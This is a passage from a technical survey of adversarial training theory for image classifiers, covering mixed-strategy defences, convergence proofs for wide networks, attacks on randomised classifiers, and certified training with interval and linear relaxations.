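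On CIFAR10 at r = 8/255, they trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks. The mixtures beat ordinary adversarial training by more than one percentage point of robust accuracy, with no loss of clean accuracy. The attack was PGD adapted to mixtures, with 100 steps and five restarts. Training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training a mixture of four took about twelve times as long. Each result is the better of two runs, so a gain of this size is suggestive at most. They also did not test whether one network would have gained as much from the extra computation.

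### Multiplicative weights with a training oracle

One can also fix the attacks and train new networks. Suppose the adversary has m rules, each assigning a perturbation to every training example, and let L_i(θ) be the average loss under rule i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The defender has a training oracle that takes any weights on the rules and returns parameters whose weighted average loss is within α of the lowest possible. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) combines this oracle with multiplicative weights, a method for choosing among options with little regret.

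1. In round t, give rule i a weight w_t(i) proportional to exp(η · S_i), where S_i is the total loss that the earlier networks θ₁, …, θ_{t−1} suffered under rule i. The weights sum to 1.
2. Call the oracle to train a network θ_t on data perturbed according to these weights.
3. After T rounds, return the mixed strategy that picks one of the T networks uniformly at random.

The adversary gradually shifts its weight towards the rules that have caused the most loss. This prevents the cycling that Balcan and colleagues found when the adversary responds only to the latest classifier. A standard argument gives the rate. Let ℓ_t be the weighted average loss of θ_t in round t.

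1. Let W_t be the sum over all rules of exp(η · total loss in the first t rounds), so W₀ = m. The ratio W_t/W_{t−1} is the weighted average of exp(ηL_i(θ_t)). Since the losses lie between 0 and 1 and have the average ℓ_t, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the ratio by exp(ηℓ_t + η²/8).
2. Multiplying these bounds over all rounds gives ln W_T ≤ ln m + η Σ ℓ_t + η²T/8. Since W_T is at least as large as its largest term, ln W_T is also at least η times the largest total loss under any single rule.
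3. Dividing by ηT shows that the largest average loss under any rule exceeds the average of the ℓ_t by at most ln m/(ηT) + η/8. With η = √(8 ln m/T), this is √(ln m/(2T)).
4. By the oracle's guarantee, each ℓ_t is within α of the lowest loss possible under the weights w_t. An average of minima never exceeds the minimum of the average, so the average of the ℓ_t is at most α above the lowest loss possible under the averaged weights.

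The mixed strategies therefore have a Nash gap of at most

α + √(ln m/(2T)).

With m = 1,000 rules, a gap of 0.05 beyond α takes about 1,400 training runs. Increasing m to a million would only double this. The theorem of Chen and colleagues has a larger error term, √(2 ln m/T), and would require about 5,500 runs. It also measures the oracle's error as a factor rather than a difference. With their faster rate for easy problems, about 170 runs are enough for the same gap of 0.05 if the oracle is exact and some network has a loss of at most 0.01 under every rule.

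The argument depends mostly on the oracle assumption, which requires near-global minimisation of a non-convex training loss for every set of weights the adversary might choose. *Online Improper Learning with an Approximation Oracle* (2018) notes that in many non-convex settings such an oracle is unavailable or NP-hard to compute. In practice, practitioners use ordinary stochastic gradient descent instead and hope that α is small. This is plausible for large networks, but nobody can measure α without knowing the global minimum.

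The finite list of rules is a second limitation. Even if the adversary used only the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, a CIFAR10 image would have 2^3072 possible perturbations. With separate weights for each image, the number of training runs would stay at about 426,000, because ln m is only about 2,100, but no computer could store the weights. Chen and colleagues extend the method to infinitely many losses by having the adversary take gradient steps instead, but this requires the loss to be concave in the adversary's variable.

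They also prove that the mixture is necessary in general, because finding a single solution with a good worst-case loss can be NP-hard even if the oracle is exact and there are only polynomially many loss functions. Averaging the predictions of the T neural networks partly avoids this problem. Cross-entropy is convex in the predicted probabilities, so the average is one deterministic classifier whose loss under every rule is at most that of the mixture.

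Their experiment used MNIST, networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and four sets of four image corruptions, such as shrinking the digit or altering the background. The method had a lower worst-case loss than training on one corruption, on each in turn, or on an even mixture. Averaging the predictions of 50 networks reduced the loss further. Across the four sets, the worst-case cross-entropy was between 1.25 and 1.31 for a randomly drawn network and between 0.19 and 0.34 for the averaged classifier. However, the corruptions did not depend on the network, so the experiment provides little evidence about robustness to attacks.

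### Particle methods

Particle methods need no fixed list on either side. They represent each player's distribution by a finite number of weighted points, called particles, and move the points as well as changing their weights. In the algorithm by García Trillos and García Trillos (2023), in *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics*, the adversary has N perturbed copies of each training example, and the defender has a collection of parameter vectors. Each round has two parts:

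1. Every perturbed copy takes a gradient step that raises the loss minus a penalty on its distance from the original. Every parameter vector takes a gradient step that lowers the loss.
2. Both players update their weights multiplicatively. The adversary shifts weight towards the copies with the highest penalised loss, and the defender towards the parameter vectors that do most to lower the loss.

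As in the method of Sinha and colleagues, a penalty on distance replaces the constraint that the adversary stay in a ball, but here the penalty need not be strong enough to make the inner problem concave.

The game xy − y³/3 shows how the two parts interact. Here the minimiser has one particle, x, and the adversary has two, at y = 1 with weight p and at y = −2 with weight 1 − p. The gradient in x is 3p − 2, so x falls when p is above 2/3. The adversary's payoff is higher at y = 1 than at y = −2 by 3x − 3, so p rises when x is above 1. If the adversary changes only the weights, in very small steps, x and p circle the saddle point x = 1, p = 2/3, and their time averages converge to it. If the particle at y = 1 also climbs its gradient, it follows √x as x changes. This damps the motion, so x and p spiral inwards near the saddle point. Without the particle at −2, x would drift to 0, as it does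 against a purely local attack.

García Trillos and García Trillos mainly have in mind networks with one hidden layer. In such a network, each particle is a single hidden unit, and the output is the weighted average of its units' outputs. The defender's distribution is therefore one wide network that makes deterministic predictions, and the loss is convex in that distribution because it is convex in the output.

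They prove that as the number of particles grows, the particle system approaches a limiting equation that describes how the two distributions evolve. This result requires compact sets and an objective that is bounded and changes smoothly with both distributions. Under further regularity assumptions, they also prove that the solutions of the limiting equation approach approximate Nash equilibria as time goes to infinity.

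The guarantee holds only approximately for a finite run, which has finitely many particles and stops at a finite time. The number of particles is the more serious concern, because reweighting can help only if some particle is already in the right region. The number needed to have one near every point grows exponentially with the number of parameters, d. The smoothness assumptions also exclude ReLU units, which García Trillos and García Trillos list among their example activations.

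### One larger network in place of a mixture

Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) ask, in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, whether a single pair of networks can replace two mixtures of networks. They first observe that many games are non-convex only in the parameters. In a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator against a discriminator, the payoff is not concave in the discriminator's weights, but it is concave in the function the discriminator computes and linear in the distribution of the generated data.

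Their proof has three steps:

1. If players can average functions and mix distributions, the game has an equilibrium by the minimax theorem.
2. Drawing K networks at random from the equilibrium mixture and weighting them equally gives nearly the same payoff against every opponent, provided K is of order (D²p/ε²) · ln(1/ε), where p is the number of parameters per network and D is the range of the payoff.
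3. K networks placed side by side, with their last layers scaled by 1/K, form one network with Kp parameters that computes their average. For distributions, a larger ReLU network can approximate the mixture by using different parts of its random input for different components.

The theorem then concerns players with p parameters each. There are networks w\* and θ\* of this size such that the most w\* can lose to any smaller opponent and the most θ\* can lose to any smaller opponent differ by at most ε. If both players choose functions, are L-Lipschitz in their parameters and have weights of at most 1, "smaller" means having at most about

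(ε/(2D)) · √(p/ln(4L√p/ε))

parameters. With D = L = 1 and ε = 0.1, a network with a million parameters has a guarantee against opponents with about 15 parameters. With a billion parameters, the figure is about 420. The theorem is therefore a statement about how the sizes scale, and it gives no algorithm for finding the two networks.

The payoff must be linear in both players' functions or distributions. This is true of the Wasserstein version of generative adversarial networks and of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide their armies among several battlefields. If a player chooses a distribution, the theorem requires a ReLU network whose random input is a single number.

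Adversarial training with cross-entropy does not qualify, because cross-entropy is convex but not linear in the classifier's output. Gidel and colleagues also regard adversarial training as a sequential game, but they developed the theorem for games in which players choose without seeing each other's choice. The third step of the proof is still useful for classifiers, because it turns the averaged classifier of Chen and colleagues into a single network, except for the final step that converts outputs to probabilities.

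### Attacking and evaluating a randomised classifier

Randomised classifiers can look more robust than they are, because the equilibrium is calculated for an attacker who can't predict the random draw and has only one attempt. In the triangle example, an attacker who sees the results of the coin tosses raises the error rate from 1/2 to 3/4, which is worse than the 2/3 of the best deterministic classifier. Repeated attempts also help the attacker, since five queries at the same midpoint have a 97% chance of producing at least one error if the classifier tosses a new coin for each query.

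An evaluator who runs PGD on a single randomly drawn network also underestimates what an attacker who knows the mixture could do, because the perturbations may not fool the other networks. Meunier and colleagues avoid this by attacking the average loss of all the networks, but that approach has a different problem.

An attack that maximizes average cross-entropy can overestimate the worst-case accuracy of a randomized classifier. For example, a classifier might pick one of two networks with equal probability in a problem with two classes. One perturbation lowers the first network's probability for the correct class to 0.001 and leaves the second's at 0.9, so the average cross-entropy is 3.5 and one network is wrong. Another lowers both probabilities to 0.4, so the average cross-entropy is 0.92 and both networks are wrong. The attack therefore uses the first perturbation, and the evaluator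 records an accuracy of 50% when the true worst case is 0%. With a single network, maximizing cross-entropy can miss an error only if there are at least three classes. Meunier and colleagues also attacked a rescaled margin, which is probably less prone to the problem because one very confident mistake counts for less.

When they evaluated a mixture of five networks with 20-step PGD, it appeared most robust at the end of training, in epoch 198, whereas smaller mixtures had peaked around epoch 101. Under a stronger attack with 100 steps, the five-network mixture was 47.6% accurate at epoch 101 and 45.3% at epoch 198. Using the weaker attack to choose a checkpoint therefore gave the worse of the two, which casts doubt on their impression that adding networks reduces robust overfitting.

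These difficulties are manageable for a small mixture. The evaluator can run every network on each perturbed input and compute the exact probability of an error, so the randomness adds no noise to the test. The attacker can compute exact gradients of the expected loss with L times the usual computation. Finding the worst perturbation is still NP-hard, as it already is for a single ReLU network.

The defender can also remove the randomness by averaging the predicted probabilities, after which ordinary attacks apply. This keeps the guarantee for cross-entropy but not for the number of errors. At a midpoint of the triangle, the averaged prediction gives two classes a probability of 1/2 each, which limits the cross-entropy to ln 2. But a user who needs a single label must choose one of the two, and a fixed choice brings the error rate back to 2/3.

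## Convergence proofs for two-layer and very wide networks

Chen and colleagues' method for mixing networks assumes an oracle that trains a network almost to the global minimum of its loss. Gradient descent provably comes close to doing this for a very wide network, and the proof still works when an attacker changes the inputs at every step. The required widths are far larger than those of any network in use, and researchers dispute whether networks trained this way can be robust at all.

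### Why wide networks are almost linear in their weights

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units, which this literature calls a two-layer network of width m:

f(θ, x) = (1/√m) · Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x).

Here σ is the activation function, and the input x has d coordinates and length 1, even after an attack. The output weights aⱼ are 1 or −1. Training changes only the hidden weights wⱼ, which together make up θ. Their coordinates start as independent Gaussians with variance 1, so each wⱼ starts with a length of about √d.

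Suppose the slope of σ is at most 1 and changes at a rate of at most 1. Each unit contributes at most 1/√m to the length of the gradient of f in θ, so the whole gradient has length at most 1. Moving θ by a total distance of order 1 can be enough to change the output by 1, and spread over m units this is only about 1/√m per unit. The second derivatives are even smaller. Each wⱼ affects only its own term of the sum, so the curvature of f in θ is at most 1/√m in any direction, and Taylor's theorem gives

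|f(θ′, x) − f(θ, x) − ∇f(θ, x) · (θ′ − θ)| ≤ ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2√m).

If θ and θ′ are both within R of the starting weights, the right-hand side is at most 2R²/√m. For fixed R, the network therefore becomes linear in θ as its width grows. Training in this range is called lazy training or the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. The bound holds for every x of length 1, so an attacker cannot find an input of that length where it fails.

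Now apply a loss ℓ that is convex and 1-Lipschitz in the output, such as the logistic loss. At any fixed input,

ℓ(θ′) ≥ ℓ(θ) + ∇ℓ(θ) · (θ′ − θ) − 2R²/√m.

Without the last term, this would be the definition of convexity.

### From regret to a bound on the attacked loss

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) combined near-convexity with the regret argument for online gradient descent. In the version below, each step ends by projecting the weights back to within distance R of their initial values. Let θ\* be the parameters in this region with the lowest worst-case loss φ, and let Lₜ(θ) be the average loss on the perturbed inputs the attack produces in step t.

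1. Let gₜ be the gradient of Lₜ at θₜ, which has length at most 1. For a step of size η, expanding the square gives ‖θₜ₊₁ − θ\*‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ\*‖² − 2η gₜ · (θₜ − θ\*) + η².
2. By near-convexity, gₜ · (θₜ − θ\*) ≥ Lₜ(θₜ) − Lₜ(θ\*) − 2R²/√m.
3. The perturbed inputs lie in the perturbation set, so Lₜ(θ\*) ≤ φ(θ\*), whatever the attack does.
4. Summing over T steps with η = R/√T bounds the average attacked loss:

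(1/T) · Σₜ Lₜ(θₜ) ≤ φ(θ\*) + R/√T + 2R²/√m.

Reaching an excess of at most ε therefore takes T = 4R²/ε² steps and a width of m = 16R⁴/ε². With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 40,000 steps and 16 million hidden units. For CIFAR10 images, such a network would have about 49 billion hidden weights.

Gao and colleagues prove a width bound of the same order, R⁴/ε², without the projection. If the weights move more than 3R from their start, their distance from θ\* has at least doubled. By the inequalities above, this can happen only if the attacked loss was within ε of φ(θ\*) at some earlier step, so training had already reached the target accuracy.

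They also cover deep ReLU networks, but keep the projection there and need a width of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ for H trained layers. They acknowledge that depth can only make this bound worse. The factor H¹⁶ is 65,536 for two layers and about 4.3 billion for four.

The theorem allows any attack, even one that changes discontinuously with θ, because step 3 requires only that the attack stay within the perturbation set. However, the guarantee covers only the loss under the attack used in training. If the attack always returns the clean image, for example, the theorem describes ordinary training. If the attack's average loss is always within c of the maximum, some visited θ has a true worst-case loss of at most φ(θ\*) + ε + c. With exact attacks, training therefore comes close to the global minimum of φ within the region, whereas the general argument using the Moreau envelope gave only a φ-stationary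 point.

### Robust networks near the starting weights

A low attacked loss also requires φ(θ\*) to be low, so there must be a robust network within distance R of the initial parameters. For their two-layer result, Gao and colleagues assume that some function in the class associated with the infinitely wide, linearised network fits every perturbed training input to any desired accuracy. They prove that this assumption holds for a squared ReLU activation, but the width is then exponential in the input dimension d.

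They also show that robust fitting needs a richer class of classifiers than ordinary fitting. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Four-layer networks with a VC dimension of order n log n can fit any labels on n inputs. To fit any labels on any n non-overlapping balls around inputs, a class needs a VC dimension of at least order nd, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR10, nd is about 154 million.

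In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) removed the exponential dependence on d and used ordinary ReLU units without a projection. They assume that any two training inputs are at least D apart, where D > 2r, and their bounds depend on γ = D(D − 2r). They build a robust network near the initialization as follows.

1. Two unit vectors at distance u have dot product 1 − u²/2. If the attacker moves xⱼ by at most r, its dot product with the original xⱼ stays at or above 1 − r²/2. Its dot product with any other training input is at most 1 − (D − r)²/2. The gap between these two numbers is γ/2.
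2. A polynomial q of degree (24/γ) · ln(48n/ε) is close to 1 above the gap and close to 0 below it. The function Σᵢ yᵢ q(xᵢ · x) is therefore close to yⱼ on the whole ball around xⱼ.
3. A wide enough network near its starting weights approximates this function at every allowed input.

The Taylor argument fails for ReLU units because they have kinks, so Zhang and colleagues prove that few units switch on or off during training. At a single input, their approximation fails with a probability that shrinks like exp(−m^(1/3)), so a width polynomial in d is enough for it to hold with high probability at every point of a fine grid over the inputs. The full proof needs a width polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ), and a number of steps polynomial in (n/ε)^(1/γ).

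The required width is very large, even though it is described as polynomial. For n = 50,000, ε = 0.1, r = 0.05 and inputs as far apart as random ones in high dimension (D ≈ 1.22), γ is about 1.38 and q has degree 296. The proof allows for coefficients of order 2^(6·296) and needs a width greater than the square of this number, which is above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if a robust network near the initialization were given, the convergence proof alone would need a width of order n⁸, or about 4 × 10³⁷. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their theorem may explain the low training losses seen in practice. That seems doubtful at these widths, although a sharper proof might need a much smaller width.

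### The objection from lazy training

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, argue that networks this close to their random start are not robust. They consider all ReLU versions of the network above in which each wⱼ has moved by at most C/√m. For any given input, with high probability over the starting weights, moving the input by one gradient step of length about 1/√d flips the prediction of every such network. Because the result holds for all these networks at once, it does not depend on how they were trained.

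At its random start, the network's output is a sum of m terms of random sign and size about 1/√m, so it is of order 1. Its gradient in x is a similar sum of vectors √d times as long, so the gradient's length is of order √d. A step of length about 1/√d along this gradient is then enough to change the sign of the output. Moving each wⱼ by C/√m changes the output by at most C and barely affects the gradient, so the robust error is still at least 90% at a radius of order 1/√d, up to logarithms, for any data distribution on the unit sphere. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, 1/√d is 0.018.

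Wang and colleagues suggest that the robust classifier assumed by Gao and colleagues may therefore not exist. They set aside the differences between the two set-ups as potentially unimportant, but the difference in initialization matters a great deal. Gao and colleagues initialize hidden units in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights, so the initial network outputs exactly zero for every input and its gradient in x is also zero.

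If each wⱼ moves by at most C/√m from this start, the input gradient of a smooth network much wider than d has length at most about 2C, instead of order √d. A perturbation of length 1/√d then changes the output by at most about 2C/√d, which is 0.036C for CIFAR10. If the network outputs 1 or −1 on its training examples, such perturbations can't flip the sign of those outputs as long as C is below about 27. Whether weights that close to the start can fit the labels depends on the data.

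The theorem does not cover the networks of Zhang and colleagues either, who scale the output weights to make the random starting function negligible. In the units used above, each wⱼ may then move by R/m^(1/6), which is much further than C/√m in a wide network.

The objection also applies only to widths between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width falls in this range until d reaches about 3 million. The experiments support the objection more directly. Wang and colleagues report that the robust accuracy of trained networks drops sharply at perturbations of about 1/√d and rises when the weights are allowed to move further from their initial values. They are also right that the convergence theorems bound the loss only on training data.

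### A guarantee for any width

Mianjy and Arora work outside the lazy regime. Their theorem holds for two-layer networks of any width and any bounded starting weights, and they also analyse the inner PGD loop. The hidden units are leaky ReLUs, with slope 1 for positive inputs and a smaller slope α > 0 for negative ones. The output weights stay fixed, here at 1/√m or −1/√m.

Let z(δ) = y f(θ, x + δ), which is negative when the perturbation δ causes a mistake. An ordinary attacker tries to raise the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)), but its slope in z is nearly zero when the network is confidently correct. Mianjy and Arora instead have the attacker maximise the reflected loss −ln(1 + e^z), which is a lower bound on the error. With two classes, the best perturbation is the same, but the slope of the reflected loss is at least 1/2 in size while the prediction is correct, so the attack does not stall.

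It also finds its way to a good perturbation if a clear enough mistake is within reach.

1. Suppose some allowed δ\* has z(δ\*) ≤ −2r(1 − α)‖θ‖.
2. At the current δ, the linear approximation of z misjudges z(δ\*) only because of hidden units that switch sign between the two perturbations. The total error is at most (1 − α)‖θ‖‖δ\* − δ‖, which is no more than 2r(1 − α)‖θ‖.
3. Hence z(δ) + ∇z(δ) · (δ\* − δ) ≤ 0. While z(δ) is positive, the attack's direction makes an acute angle with the direction to δ\*, and a short enough step brings δ closer to δ\*.

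Let p be the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class at the best perturbation found, and p\* the same probability at δ\*. After T steps of size η ≤ 1/‖θ‖², the theorem gives p\* ≤ 2p + 4r²/(ηT). Since p\* is at least 1/2, p is at least nearly 1/4 when T is large. This is enough for the training proof, although the attack may not make the network misclassify the input.

For the outer loop, they assume that the data are linearly separable with a margin larger than r. Some unit vector v has y v·x ≥ γ > r on every example, and inputs have length at most B. Every descent step at a perturbed input then moves the hidden weights towards an arrangement in which each wⱼ points along v or −v, depending on the sign of its output weight. Because the slope of a leaky ReLU is never below α, this progress does not depend on which units are active. If the starting weights are small, training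 needs at most about

64(B + r)²/((γ − r)²α²ε²)

steps, each on a fresh example, to bring a weakened form of the robust test error down to 2ε. With B = 1, γ = 0.2, r = 0.1, α = 0.75 and ε = 0.05, this is 5.5 million steps. The attacks need more steps as the weights grow, and the worst-case bound on their total is about 2 × 10¹⁴.

A linear classifier would also solve this problem, as Mianjy and Arora acknowledge, and its worst perturbation has a closed form. But they say no guarantee was known for neural networks even in this simple setting. Their theorem also bounds error on new data, which the theorems for wide networks do not.

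The weakened error is a more serious limitation. It counts only perturbations that push z below −2r(1 − α)‖θ‖, but a perturbation of length r can change z by at most r‖θ‖. For α ≤ 1/2, only inputs that the network already misclassifies can have such a perturbation, so the theorem guarantees no robustness beyond ordinary accuracy. Mianjy and Arora state a version with an arbitrarily small threshold, but they get it by shrinking the output weights, which shrinks z in the same proportion. The guarantee becomes meaningful only as α approaches 1, where the network is almost linear.

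### Two wide networks as players

The results so far concern the classifier's loss. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, bound the Nash gap of a game in which each player chooses the weights of its own two-layer network. If F and G are the outputs of the two networks on their data, the objective has the form

I₁(F) + I₂(F, G) − I₃(G),

where I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex and I₂ is bilinear. The game is convex-concave in the outputs but not in the weights, so it is called a hidden convex-concave game.

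The hidden structure leads to the two-sided PŁ condition. Let g be the gradient of the objective in the minimiser's outputs, J the matrix of derivatives of these outputs in its weights, and s the smallest factor by which Jᵀ can stretch a vector. The gradient in the weights is Jᵀg. If I₁ is μ-strongly convex,

½‖Jᵀg‖² ≥ ½s²‖g‖² ≥ μs² · (objective − its minimum over the minimiser's outputs).

The same holds for the maximiser, so both players satisfy a PŁ inequality as long as s is bounded away from zero. Although s can be zero for some weights, in a wide, randomly initialised network it is large at initialisation and stays large within some distance of the initial weights.

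The proof must still show that training never leaves this region. The algorithm is alternating GDA, in which the maximiser responds to the minimiser's updated weights. Under the PŁ condition, the steps shrink geometrically, so their total length is proportional to the square root of a weighted sum of two initial errors, namely the excess of the worst-case loss over its equilibrium value and how far the maximiser is from its best response. With enough width, this total is less than the radius of the good region, and the method reaches any accuracy ε in on the order of log(1/ε) rounds. As Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out, the proof implies that the random start is already fairly close to equilibrium.

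The theorem requires a width of order μ²n³/d, up to logarithmic factors, for n examples in d dimensions. If μ and the unstated constant are both 1, a data set the size of CIFAR10 needs about 4 × 10¹⁰ hidden units per player, and doubling n multiplies this by eight. The paper contrasts this cubic growth with linear growth for ordinary minimisation. The theorem also assumes that the activations are smooth and that a saddle point exists.

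In a separate theorem, both networks have fixed random weights and the players choose the inputs. The payoff is a bilinear function of the networks' outputs plus a small quadratic penalty on each player's outputs. If the hidden layers are at least 256 times as wide as the inputs and outputs, and the random weights and starting inputs are suitably scaled, alternating GDA finds an ε-approximate saddle point within O(1/ε) rounds, up to a logarithmic factor.

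The main theorem does not cover adversarial training, although they list it among their motivating applications. The classifier's weights and the perturbation enter the loss through the same network, as f(θ, x + δ), so there are no separate outputs F and G that each depend on one player's choice. The theorem is also for unconstrained problems, whereas a perturbation must stay in a ball, where the PŁ condition can fail. The theorem on inputs is closer because the adversary chooses an input, but its networks keep their random weights, so there is no classifier to train.

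## Convex reformulations and certified upper bounds

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss φ(θ). Certified training instead replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound φ̄(θ) that can be computed exactly, so training becomes ordinary minimisation of φ̄. Wherever training stops, φ is at most φ̄. The bound is usually still non-convex in θ, so training may miss its minimum, and that minimum may be far above the minimum of φ. For networks with one hidden layer, a different reformulation makes the training problem convex.

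### Interval bounds

The simplest bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which two groups led by Gowal and Mirman introduced in 2018. IBP computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time.

1. Start with the interval from xⱼ − r to xⱼ + r for each input coordinate.
2. Consider a unit that computes w·z + b, where the interval for zⱼ has midpoint cⱼ and half-width hⱼ. The unit's interval has midpoint w·c + b and half-width Σⱼ |wⱼ|hⱼ.
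3. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so apply it to both ends of the interval.
4. At the output, take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for every other class. The cross-entropy of these scores is the upper bound on the loss.

This takes about twice the computation of a forward pass. If the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this method, or one with tighter bounds, proves the prediction correct under every allowed perturbation. Robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

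In the first layer, the interval's half-width is r‖w‖₁, which is exact, as for a linear classifier. The intervals become less accurate in later layers because interval arithmetic treats the units as if they could vary independently. For example, the network relu(x) + relu(−x) with x in [−1, 1] computes |x|, so its maximum is 1. Each hidden unit ranges over [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives a maximum of 2, although the two units can't both be 1 for the same x.

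### Linear relaxations and duality

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, use a bound that keeps track of how the units depend on the input. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0. They replace the equation a = relu(z) with three inequalities:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The pairs (z, a) that satisfy the constraints form a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU on [l, u]. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear on this interval and needs no relaxation.

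In the example, the third inequality gives relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The two right-hand sides add to 1 for every x, so the relaxation finds the true maximum. The relaxation is not always exact, however. For relu(x) − relu(x), computed by two separate units, the true maximum is 0, but the linear relaxation gives 1/2 and intervals give 1.

The relaxed maximum is the value of a linear program with a variable for every unit. Solving one such program for each image and each wrong class at every training step would be far too slow. Duality turns the maximum into a minimum over dual variables, so training can minimize over these variables and θ together.

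1. The goal is an upper bound on Σⱼ cⱼ relu(zⱼ), where each zⱼ is a linear function of the perturbation, plus a constant.
2. Where cⱼ is positive, replace the ReLU with the upper edge of its triangle. Where cⱼ is negative, replace it with αⱼzⱼ for some αⱼ between 0 and 1. This line is never above the ReLU.
3. The result is linear in the perturbation. Its maximum over the ℓ∞ ball is its value at the clean input plus r times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.
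4. Every choice of the αⱼ gives a valid bound. By linear programming duality, the lowest of these bounds equals the relaxed maximum.

For relu(x) − relu(x), steps 2 and 3 give the bound 1/2 + |1/2 − α|. This bound is smallest at α = 1/2, where it equals the relaxed maximum of 1/2.

The min-max problem is now a minimisation over θ and the αⱼ together. Wong and Kolter simplify it further by fixing αⱼ = u/(u − l), which is also 1/2 in this example. In a deeper network, the calculation runs backwards through the layers and is almost identical to backpropagation, so one backward pass gives a bound. The method also needs l and u for every hidden unit, which it finds in the same way, layer by layer, with an extra backward calculation for each unit.

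Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a proven test error below 5.8% under any attack within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. They compare this with a proven bound of 35% from concurrent work by Raghunathan and others, whose method applied only to two-layer networks. Wong and Kolter's method and interval training both minimise an upper bound on φ, so they certify the network they find without solving the original min-max problem.

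### When interval training provably converges

In one setting, minimising the interval bound also achieves zero robust error on the training set. In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) use the two-layer network and random initialisation of the lazy-training proofs, with m ReLU units. They minimise the interval bound on the logistic loss by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps).

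The theorem has three kinds of condition, for n training examples with d coordinates each:

- **Data:** every input coordinate lies between r and 1, the inputs are not too short, and no perturbed version of one input is parallel to a perturbed version of another.
- **Radius:** r is below a threshold of order p²λ₀²/(d^2.5 n⁴), where p is the allowed probability of failure. The number λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares how the examples' certified margins depend on the weights. It is positive under the data condition.
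- **Width:** m is at least of order n⁸d³/(p⁴λ₀⁴) when r = 0, and this requirement grows without limit as r approaches the threshold.

Training then reaches zero certified error on the training set with probability at least 1 − p. The proof supports the version given here. The published theorem differs from it in two places, with n³ instead of n⁴ in the radius condition and a plus sign instead of a minus in the width condition.

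Widening the network can't make up for a large radius r, because it also loosens the intervals. At random initialization, each hidden unit's interval has a half-width of about 0.8rd, so m units with output weights of size 1/√m give a total uncertainty of order rd√m. The initial certified loss therefore grows like √m, as does the training time the proof covers, so widening the network helps only if r is already below the threshold.

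The radius r must be below a threshold of about 6 × 10⁻²⁶ when n = 10,000, d = 784, p = 0.1, and λ₀ and the unstated constants equal 1. In experiments at realistic radii, Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell the MNIST digits 2 and 5 apart. At r = 0.04 the certified training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden units, and at larger radii it was close to 50%, no better than guessing. These runs kept r fixed, whereas practitioners usually raise it gradually from zero to make training more stable.

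### Why tighter relaxations can train worse networks

Certified training often works worse with a tighter bound, although one would expect it to work better. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) trains the same networks with five relaxations and certifies each network with the relaxation used to train it. It measures a relaxation's tightness by how much the relaxation can certify on one normally trained network, over a range of radii. DeepZ gives the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's method. CROWN uses the same upper line as DeepZ but chooses between two lower lines, and CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. The hBox relaxation uses intervals only for ReLUs whose input can have either sign.

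| Relaxation | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified, MNIST, r = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR10, r = 8/255 | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | No | No |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory | No | No |

The loosest relaxation, IBP, gave the best result in both columns. The one exception elsewhere was a fully connected network for FashionMNIST, a data set of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP (R) certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

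The cause must be the optimisation. On any fixed network, a strictly tighter relaxation certifies every example that a looser one does, so its best achievable certified accuracy is at least as high. Jovanović and colleagues therefore looked for properties that make a bound hard to minimise, and identified two.

First, CROWN's bounds can be discontinuous in the weights. CROWN bounds relu(z) from below by 0 if −l ≥ u, and by z otherwise. Consider the output relu(x + w) + 1 with x in [−1, 1] and a trainable weight w, so that l = w − 1 and u = w + 1. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN's lower bound on the output is 1, which is exact. For w just above 0, the lower line is z, so the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop, so a descent step can cross it and make the certified loss much worse.

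The second is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. DeepZ and CROWN multiply by the slope u/(u − l), where both l and u depend on the weights, so over several layers the bounds become ratios of high-degree polynomials. By a worst-case count, the degree can be as high as 60,000 for three layers of weights with 100 units each. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent stops.

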